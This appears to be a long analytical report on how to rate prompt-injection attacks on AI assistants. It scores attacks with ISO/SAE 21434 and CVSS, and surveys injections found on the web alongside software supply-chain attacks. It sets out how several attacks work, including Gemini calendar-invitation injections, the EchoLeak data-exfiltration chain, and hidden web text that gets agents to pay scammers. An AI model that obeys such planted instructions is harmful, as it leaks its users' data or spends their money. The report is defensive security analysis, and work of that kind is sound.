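Few security teams know how often a model will obey planted text, or how often someone would notice a failed attempt. They still have to decide which flaws to fix first, so they use schemes that turn rough judgements about difficulty into a rating. The car industry's ISO/SAE 21434 standard includes one such scheme, and much of the software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but neither was designed with language models in mind.

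### Adding up the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for protecting cars against hackers, has four levels of attack feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines them by effort, from high feasibility for an attack that takes little effort to very low feasibility for one that takes very high effort. An assessor can choose the level by estimating the "attack potential", a method from an older standard for evaluating security products. The assessor picks an option for each of five factors and, according to No Magic's documentation for its modelling software, adds up the points.

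The last column scores the stranger who emails an employee's assistant to get her password-reset emails.

| Factor | Points | The stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 1: a few days practising on his own copy |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 3: ordinary hacking skills |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0: anyone can subscribe to the assistant |
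| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0: he can write at any time |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0: a laptop |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The stranger's attack scores 4, so its feasibility is high.

Of the five factors, only time can reflect the chance that the model obeys, because it covers how long it takes to find the weakness and carry out a successful attack. In the first invented example, each email had a 0.9% chance of working. If the stranger sends one a day and the attempts are independent, he needs about 77 days for a 50% chance of success. That raises his time score from 1 point to 17 and his total to 20, which makes the attack's feasibility low. But if any of 1,000 employees' passwords would do, he can email them all at once and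 expect nine successes, so the feasibility is high again. The score therefore means little until the assessor has decided whether the victim is one particular employee or any of them.

The weights also make the result very sensitive to guesses about time. Raising the estimate from one month to two adds 13 points, more than the whole range of any other factor. *PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the standard for fixing its weights in advance, because assessors can't adjust them to suit a particular kind of system and may get misleading results. The criticism is about in-car networks, but it applies at least as well to AI assistants, which are further from the standard's original purpose.

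### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapted the standard to rate attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They thought the industry underestimated such attacks because people assumed an attacker would need machine-learning expertise, expensive hardware and access to the model's weights. Their attacker had none of these, but knew the victim's email address and could send an email or calendar invitation or share a file.

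The team described 14 scenarios, including the attack that streamed video of a victim over Zoom. In most of them, the instructions were in the title of an invitation, and Gemini read them when the victim asked about upcoming meetings. Google had tried to stop one of Gemini's component agents, such as the calendar agent, from starting another, such as the one that controls home appliances. The team got round this by telling Gemini to act later, when the victim next replied with something like "thanks". By then the instructions had reached the central model, which was allowed to start any agent.

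Each scenario got two scores. The impact score was the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood score was the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. Five of the factors came from the car standard, and the sixth was how much the victim had to do. By the definitions in the paper, a typical attack scored as follows:

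- Equipment: 3, because a laptop was enough
- Expertise: 2, for someone with the skills of a computing graduate
- Window of opportunity: 3, because the attacker could act at any time
- Knowledge: 2, because he needed the victim's email address
- Preparation time: 3, for less than a day
- User interaction: 2, because the victim only had to ask about meetings or emails

The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because the threshold is 2.4. Combining likelihood with impact, the team rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. They report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, although 10 of 14 is 71%. The critical scenarios were the Zoom attack, opening the windows of the victim's home, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread from one mailbox to another. The team extrapolated the worm from the email theft.

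The label "very likely" is misleading because it means that an attack takes little effort. An attack could receive this rating even if it fails most of the time.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then extended the use of confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google described the scenarios as "theoretical" in its statement, though it also thanked the researchers for helping to shut down a novel attack. Google says it tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but those tests were internal.

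### When a language model supplies the expertise

The researchers also estimated how much risk would remain if Google adopted five safeguards they proposed, such as isolating the component agents from each other. They assumed an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. These requirements lowered the average to 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely", and the six most serious risks fell to medium.

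These assumptions were not tested. If someone with ordinary computing skills could do the work, expertise would score 2 instead of 1. That one-point change would raise the average to 1.33 and return all six risks to high.

That change is plausible, because an attacker can now get much of the expertise from a language model. Hofer and colleagues' attacks worked much more often when a stronger model wrote the text, even though nobody's hacking skills had improved. They didn't attack Gemini or these safeguards, and setting up the search took skilled researchers. But once someone has built such a tool, a much less skilled person can use it.

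In the car standard, this would lower the scores for both time and expertise. An attack that takes an expert six months gets 23 points for the two combined, but if a proficient attacker with a good model can do it in a week, it gets 4. The attacker may also need less knowledge of the target. Schneier and colleagues point out that planted text can get the hijacked model to look for useful files and tools after the attack has begun, so the attacker doesn't have to know about them in advance.

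### EchoLeak, scored term by term

CVSS gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has four terms for how hard the flaw is to exploit:

- Attack vector: whether the attacker can work over the internet or has to be closer, up to physically touching the device
- Attack complexity: low or high, depending on whether success needs conditions the attacker can't control
- Privileges required: what kind of account the attacker needs, if any
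- User interaction: whether another person has to take part

The remaining terms describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether it extends beyond the component that has the flaw (the "scope").

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Labs found it, and one of them described it as a "zero-click" vulnerability in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

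1. An outsider emails an employee. The planted instructions look like an ordinary business request to the reader, so Microsoft's injection filter misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter should remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
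4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It blocks sites that aren't on an approved list, but a Microsoft service on that list passes the request on to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high).

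| Term | Microsoft | NVD | What it reflects in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | An email is enough |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | The attacker can reuse a working email |
| Privileges required | None | None | He needs no account in the organisation |
| User interaction | None | None | Nobody has to click on anything |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Whether the harm goes beyond Copilot itself |
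| Confidentiality | High | High | Internal data leaks |
| Integrity | Low | None | Whether the attack also alters anything |
| Availability | None | None | Copilot keeps working |

The two organisations disagree only about the harm. They gave the same answers on all four terms for difficulty, which CVSS converts into numbers and multiplies:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists this exploitability score. It is the highest that CVSS 3.1 allows, and a higher score means a flaw is easier to exploit.

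Two of the four answers are debatable. One is the rating of "none" for user interaction. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, but she does have to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral assume she will do so at least occasionally. Nassi and colleagues faced the same problem with Gemini and called their attacks "1/2-click". The rating is reasonable if employees use Copilot all day, and it distinguishes EchoLeak from an earlier Copilot flaw, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), which leaked data only if the victim clicked a link. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". Version 4.0 adds an option for passive involvement, which would suit EchoLeak better, but *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the version 4.0 score as pending.

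Low complexity is also a surprising rating for an attack that had to get past two filters and a list of approved sites. The rating is low because CVSS measures how hard it is to use a flaw the attacker already understands, whereas the car standard also counts the work of finding it. Suppose several kinds of expert took a month to find EchoLeak, with no secret knowledge or special equipment. The car standard would give it 12 points and rate its feasibility high. If they took two months, it would score 25 points and its feasibility would be very low.

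Other answers to the two debatable terms would change the CVSS scores considerably.

| Terms for difficulty | With Microsoft's view of the harm | With NVD's view of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| High complexity | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Both | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Reasonable assessors could therefore put the same flaw anywhere from medium to critical.

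A high score also doesn't mean that anyone is likely to use the flaw. Another Copilot vulnerability from 2025 received the same answers and the same 9.3 score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reports that Microsoft thought exploitation "less likely" and that a separate forecasting system put the chance of it within 30 days at about 0.5%. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assesses exploitation and impact separately. For EchoLeak, it recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total (reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

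### Chance and model updates

CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if an attacker can expect repeatable success. That works for most software flaws, because the same input to the same program usually has the same effect. But the same email may hijack a model once and fail the next time. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5, and two levels of complexity can't express much of that difference. Rating attacks on both models as low complexity would hide the difference, while rating them as high would be wrong for an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

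A model's behaviour can also change overnight. A flaw in ordinary software normally stays the same until someone changes the code, and AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* criticises CVSS for treating vulnerabilities as fixed properties of code. The company behind an AI assistant can replace its model without changing the surrounding software, so an attack that worked one day may fail the next. An attack that used to fail may also start working, because newer and more capable models aren't always more resistant. Schneier and colleagues expect any particular jailbreak to become less effective as vendors update their models, but expect attackers to keep finding new ones.

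Some parts of a rating should stay accurate longer than others. EchoLeak depended on Copilot following injected instructions, but also on the software loading an image through an approved service. If Microsoft closes that route, it will stay closed even if a later model follows injected instructions more readily. A security team could rate the agent's permissions and outgoing connections once, review them when they change, and retest how readily the agent follows injected instructions with every new model. A single number with no model version or date doesn't show which part of the rating is outdated.

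### OWASP's score for AI agents

In *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, a post for a security vendor, Westcott (2026) argues that methods built around the public catalogue of vulnerabilities were never designed for AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a replacement called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It presented a draft in late 2025, and Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026.

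AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for features of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. The result is still a number from 0 to 10. The factors listed in AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) also include non-determinism, the possibility that the agent responds differently to the same input. OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

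This improves the rating by taking permissions into account. An assistant that sends mail without asking should get a worse score than one that needs approval, even if both run on the same model. But noting that an agent is unpredictable is much less useful than knowing whether it obeys planted text 0.5% or 8.5% of the time, which a security team can learn only by testing the agent.

### The promptware kill chain

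Security teams also use "kill chains", which divide an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. Schneier and colleagues use the word "promptware" for planted text that behaves like malware, and they divide such attacks into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the text gets into the model's prompt.
2. Privilege escalation: it gets the model past its safety limits, usually by jailbreaking.
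3. Reconnaissance: it has the model find out what data and tools are available.
4. Persistence: it stays in a mailbox, document or memory, where the model may read it again.
5. Command and control: it has the model fetch new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: it spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Action on the objective: the model steals data, spends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

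An attack can skip stages. EchoLeak had four: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and the theft itself.

The team applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the 3 from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. No attack had more than five stages. The team chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so part of the increase may come from researchers attempting more elaborate attacks. The agents also gained memory and tools over this period, which made more stages possible.

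The kill chain gives no numerical score, and the number of stages is a poor guide to how easy an attack is, although an attack that needs more stages has more places to fail. The kill chain is more useful for judging how much damage could follow once an injection succeeds. An assistant with no long-term memory and no way to contact other systems is a smaller risk than one with both, even if they are equally likely to follow injected instructions.

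In January 2026, the vendor Kodem Security called an earlier five-stage version of the scheme "directionally right and operationally incomplete" in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*. Among other things, it complained that the paper had no rules to ensure that different analysts would classify an incident the same way, and no list of the signs of each stage that defenders should look for in their logs.

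The seven-stage version still has the first of these problems. It counts EchoLeak as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot might retrieve it again, but another analyst could reasonably treat that as part of initial access. The paper's abstract also reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while its introduction reports at least 15 and its table adds up to 22.

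Kodem Security also objected to treating jailbreaking as privilege escalation. It argues that the limits that matter are the agent's permissions and the software that enforces them. In its view, many serious attacks need no jailbreak because the model is only doing things it normally does, as with the stranger's request to forward some emails. Kodem has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that enforces such limits, but the results for CaMeL and similar designs support the argument.

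Its last major objection was that the chain began too late and left out how attackers choose a target and adapt their text to it. The newer version includes reconnaissance, but only after the text has reached the model. Most of the time and expertise that the car standard counts goes into the work before that point, so a security team would still need to estimate the attacker's effort separately to rate an attack's difficulty.

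## What real attackers have been observed to do

Ratings such as the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak describe what an attacker could do, while records of real activity can show what attackers have done. Each of the three views implies a different pattern in those records. If agents are easy to hijack in many settings, thefts should be common by now. If attacks work only in narrow conditions, there should be many attempts and few successes. If an agent's permissions determine the difficulty, losses should fall mainly on people whose agents can spend money, send messages or run commands.

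Reports of real attacks often don't distinguish between finding planted text, an agent obeying it, and a person losing something as a result. Researchers have found thousands of examples of planted text on the web, and tests show that some agents obey it. But the main reports from 2026 don't confirm that anyone has lost money or data because of it.

### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google described a search for planted text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Most pages that contain typical injection phrases turned out to be articles about prompt injection, so the researchers narrowed their results in three steps:

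1. They searched for common phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or remarks addressed to AI readers.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage, and whether it belonged in the document or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed what was left.

Most of the remaining text fell into six categories.

| Category | What one example tried to do |
|---|---|
| Harmless pranks | Make an assistant change its tone |
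| Helpful guidance | Add relevant context to an AI summary |
| Search promotion | Get assistants to recommend one business over others |
| Deterring AI agents | Send the agent to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Steal data, apparently as a website author's experiment |
| Destruction | Delete all the files on the user's machine |

Google found only a few attempts at data theft and little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Google thought the instructions to delete files were unlikely to work. Most of the destructive instructions seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or playing pranks.

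When Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, it found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also reported the change between only two dates, and it doesn't seem to have published a later scan.

The scan also left out the places where an attacker can best reach a particular victim. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. Google promised a separate study of injections on social media, but that doesn't seem to have appeared either. The archive also contains no private emails, shared documents or calendar invitations. Someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, so even people who think hijacking is easy should expect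 attackers to struggle most on the public web.

The search phrases may also have made attackers look less skilled than they are. The email that fooled ChatGPT in OpenAI's example and the injections that worked on GPT-5 read like ordinary parts of the user's work, so a search for text telling an AI to ignore earlier instructions would probably miss them. Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wording.

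### Who plants the text, and whether it works

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 possible injections. After checking these, partly in groups of similar cases, they confirmed 12,075 on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

That is about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one roughly every three and a half years. This is only a rough guide, because agents don't choose pages at random and some attackers work to get their pages into search results. Still, it suggests that ordinary users are much safer because attackers have trouble getting agents to read their text.

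Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supplied, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. A scammer who runs his own site counts as its operator, so the first figure doesn't mean that operators' injections are harmless. But few people seem to be planting injections in comments on other people's sites, which would be one way to reach agents whose users only visit pages they trust.

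Most of the text was not aimed at stealing anything. In a larger collection that included pages from two other search services, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, was just a request for random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed injections, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main article, models obeyed in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. These figures are for the crude injections already on the web, and a skilled attacker could probably do better.

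### Finds by security vendors

Security companies have described similar examples in more alarming terms. They sell protection against these attacks, so their claims about the danger call for more caution than the examples themselves.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten examples that the vendor Forcepoint found on live websites. One gives complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another asks for a command that would delete files. Others look like jokes. A blog's hidden footer asks AI summaries to credit its author and keep mentioning cows, while another site forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page and suggests a poem about corn instead. A third asks for a secret API key but also tells the AI not to reveal the "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle.

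Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent reading the page and carrying out a real action. His evidence is the text on the pages, and he doesn't identify any agent that obeyed it or any victim. A Forcepoint marketing page still calls the ten examples "working attacks".

He also argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. But a popular request for random numbers could also spread because site owners copy each other's jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google's team nor Forcepoint's found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

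*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes a more determined attempt. A scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 injections, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attackers hid them in various ways, such as invisible text or code that wrote the instructions only after the page had loaded, and labelled the methods in the page's source. They were clearly trying to get past a real safeguard, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-review system in use.

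Unit 42 rates the severity of each injection by the harm it would do if it worked, because it has little information about which ones succeed. It classifies 14.2% of its detections as data destruction, which it rates critical, but one of its examples is only a hidden line asking the AI reading it to delete its database. The largest group, at 28.6%, only tried to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan.

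Unit 42 and Forcepoint both reported the page with the $5,000 request, so adding up the vendors' finds would count some sites twice.

### A fake software library that charged agents $3

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by another vendor in July 2026, describes a scam that was plainly designed to take money from agents:

1. The scammer fills a page with keywords about a fake Python library, so that an agent looking for help with it is likely to find the page.
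2. Hidden text, and data meant for search engines, inform the agent that it needs a $3 developer licence to fix an error.
3. The agent pays by card or sends about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer's wallet.
4. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake API key, so the purchase appears to have worked.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

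This is good evidence that the scam could work on some agents, but not that it has worked. The wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size would not show that an agent had paid, because the page offers the same licence to human visitors. Card payments leave no public record that researchers could check.

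Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", although they came from a sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further, stating that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler found no theft, but anyone counting incidents from that database would record one.

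Zscaler's second find was a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the page told AI systems to treat it as the official site. The results depended on what else the model could see:

- With the real DeBank site for comparison, no model accepted the fake.
- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

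An attacker can't rely on text that fooled a model in isolation, because an ordinary search for DeBank would probably return the real site too.

### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint, which sells email security, found people on closed criminal forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint published the findings in *Notes from Underground* in July 2026, and they were the source of reports in August that criminals were building injection tools.

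The samples use routes that web scans can't cover. One email contains white text on a white background that tells a mail assistant to upload sensitive files. A calendar invitation hides a similar request in the meeting's agenda, with an instruction to delete the text afterwards. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim never accepts it. Nassi and colleagues had already used similar calendar invitations against Gemini, so criminals may be starting to copy published research. Google had seen little sign of such copying on the web.

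Other sellers planned to put instructions in the image descriptions of online advertisements. If that worked, an attacker could reach agents on reputable sites without bringing them to his own site.

These tools may not work as advertised. Proofpoint acknowledges that one sample PDF has its instructions in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and it describes the methods as still experimental. Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the methods widely. The security company Rapid7 similarly notes that few outsiders have verified the capabilities of GhostGPT, an AI tool sold to criminals. The advertisements show that sellers expect a market, but they are weaker evidence of actual attacks than a stolen file would be.

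### Why there are so few confirmed losses

There are at least four possible reasons, and more than one could be true.

| Possible reason | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Most attacks fail | Text from real pages should rarely work in tests |
| Few agents could do much damage | Attackers should aim mainly at summaries, rankings and approvals, and losses should rise as agents gain powers |
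| Older methods pay better | Criminals should keep targeting people, and add injections where doing so costs little |
| Successes go unseen | Organisations that record what their agents read and do should find more successful attacks than others |

The tests of text from real pages fit the first explanation. Models followed it at most 8% of the time in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, and 22 of 26 refused to pay for Zscaler's fake licence. But attackers could use better text. In the LivePI tests, planted emails worked up to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports that hidden text reliably steered an unprotected email summariser in a laboratory test for Forcepoint. So failure can explain why the crude text on the web has done little visible harm, but not why so few attackers seem to have tried anything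 better.

Confirmed losses may have been few partly because a hijacked agent used to be of little use to a thief. Google says that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, and much of the planted text on the web tries only to change what an AI system writes or recommends. People who emphasise limiting agents' permissions would also expect this. The explanation should apply less as more people use agents like OpenClaw, or let Claude Code act without asking first. If it was the main reason, confirmed losses should start to rise soon, even if models become no easier to fool.

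Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Several finds fit this. The fake library charges human developers as well as agents, and the fake DeBank site is an ordinary imitation with hidden text added. In *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers set up decoy AI servers that anyone could use. Attackers sent prompts directly to the models, including one that solicited bitcoin donations, so they didn't need to plant text for an agent to find.

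A scammer can try to deceive both people and agents with the same page. Adding a hidden paragraph to a page he has already built takes almost no effort, so he might do it even if it seldom works. Better returns from deceiving people could explain the lack of large campaigns aimed only at agents, but not why the injections scammers have already added to their pages have led to no confirmed losses.

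People who think agents are easy to hijack therefore have to rely heavily on the fourth explanation, that successful attacks go unseen, which is plausible. GPT-5 usually finished the user's task even when it also did what the attacker wanted, and entrants in Gray Swan's competition hid thousands of successful attacks from the simulated user. A $3 charge may go unnoticed. If an assistant leaks a password, the company may find out only when someone uses it, and by then nobody may connect the theft to an email the assistant read weeks earlier.

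Only so many thefts could stay hidden, though. Suppose each successful theft has a 1 in 100 chance that someone will trace it to planted text and publish the case. The chance that 300 thefts would produce no published case is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 thefts to bring that chance down to 5%. These detection rates are invented, but they suggest that hundreds or even a few thousand thefts could have gone unnoticed, though probably not hundreds of thousands.

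Anyone can see the payments a cryptocurrency wallet receives, so the scammer's wallet was a rare chance to look for attacks that had succeeded unnoticed. No payment matched the requested amount, which is modest evidence that the scam had not worked through that route. Outsiders have no similar way to check for thefts through email or shared documents. Finding those would require records linking an agent's actions to the text it had just read, so Underhill advises companies to log both content sources and tool calls.

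## Attacks through software dependencies and how their difficulty compares

Attacks through software packages are much better documented than prompt injection, with named victims and timelines accurate to the minute. They appeal to attackers partly because installing one package usually installs many others. In *The Rising Threat of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Mainardi (2023) set up a new web application that listed 12 packages but installed 345. Malicious code in any of those could have reached his computer. Attackers have four main ways to get it there, which take anywhere from a few minutes to more than two years.

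### Look-alike names

The easiest route is typosquatting, or publishing a package whose name people might confuse with a popular one. The attacker needs only a free registry account. In 2022, someone published rustdecimal, which imitated the popular library rust_decimal and ran a malicious program when a developer's code called it. *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, also describes a 2023 campaign in which attackers registered 900 variations on the names of 40 popular Python packages.

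After publishing an imitation package, a typosquatter has to wait for somebody to install it by mistake, which is why these campaigns use so many names. Trail of Bits says typosquatters have targeted packages with a combined 1.2 billion weekly downloads, but that figure is for the real packages, not the imitations.

A malicious package that few people install can escape notice for a long time. Attackers began publishing the eight npm packages of the MALFEX campaign in August 2023. Three years later, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the packages had reached 40,000 downloads. That is an average of 5,000 each, and some of those downloads probably came from automated scanners and mirrors. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) adds that public security advisories didn't cover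 all of the packages, so a developer who checked the advisories could have missed the threat.

### Dependency confusion

In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how an attacker could get a package installed at companies without relying on someone to mistype a package name. Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number in the public registry, the company's tools may install the attacker's package instead. Willison (2021) pointed out that one setting of pip, Python's package installer, made it check both registries and install the higher version.

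The main difficulty is finding out what a company calls its internal packages, but Birsan found that many of these names had leaked or were easy to guess. His test packages reached 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. MacRumors (2021) reports that the companies' systems fetched the packages automatically, so he didn't have to deceive anyone. According to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021), he earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem.

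In 2022, an attacker used the same method against PyTorch, a machine-learning library, by copying the name of one of its internal packages. PyTorch's nightly test versions included the attacker's code for five days before anyone noticed. A company can prevent this attack by making its tools install internal packages only from its private registry.

### Publishing as someone else

A package's maintainer looks after it and publishes new versions. If an attacker takes over the maintainer's account, developers who already use the package will get the attacker's code when they update, even if they make no mistake while installing it.

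In September 2025, a maintainer known as qix received an email that appeared to come from npm's support team and asked him to update his two-factor authentication. The email led to a fake site that, according to Upwind, collected his username, password and a live one-time code. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that the attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages, which stayed up for roughly two hours. A security company's monitoring flagged the code within minutes.

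Those packages had over 2 billion downloads a week, yet the attackers seem to have stolen about five cents in ether and $20 in another cryptocurrency. *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025) quoted these figures from the Security Alliance on the day of the attack. The malicious code ran only in web browsers and tried to steal cryptocurrency. With the same access, the attackers could have tried to steal developers' passwords instead, as other attackers soon did.

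Taking over an account can require much more work than sending one email. Before the attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library, attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his description of what happened. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake profiles of its staff. During a video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was the missing update, which gave them control of his machine.

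The attackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Outsiders noticed about 40 minutes later, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the outsiders' warnings. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its own customers. The total was presumably higher, since most axios users aren't Huntress customers.

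Some of these attackers have government backing. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* that Amazon has linked four npm attacks to a North Korean group. A group like that can easily spend two weeks preparing an attack, but that much work would deter many ordinary criminals.

### Hijacking a project's release system

In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of TanStack's web development packages without stealing a maintainer's password or npm token. The attackers combined three known types of weakness, which GitLab lists in its advisory:

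1. They proposed a change to the project's code, and an unsafe setting made its automated system run code from their copy of the project.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release system also used.
3. When the release system ran, their code took a short-lived publishing token from its memory.

Attackers published 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages had valid certificates showing that they came from TanStack's own release system, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). An outside researcher spotted the attack within 26 minutes.

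The TanStack incident scored 9.6 on CVSS, only slightly higher than the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak, even though the TanStack attackers stole credentials from companies and EchoLeak had no known victims.

### Worms that find their own next victim

The code in the TanStack packages was a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025. According to Microsoft, a later variant called ChainDrop searches a developer's computer for npm publishing tokens, lists every package those tokens can publish, adds itself to the latest version of each, and publishes the result as a routine update. The attacker has to break in only once, because any victim who maintains packages gives the worm more packages to infect.

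| Wave | npm packages affected |
|---|---|
| September and November 2025 | Roughly 800 |
| 11 May 2026, beginning with TanStack | 169 by the end of the day |
| 19 May 2026, mostly AntV charting tools | 323 |
| August 2026, ChainDrop | More than 400 |

BeyondMachines reports that the November 2025 wave used more than 350 maintainers' accounts and ran for three days before anyone detected it. These attacks have also become easier to copy, because the worm's source code has been public since 12 May 2026. Unit 42 has already seen copycats.

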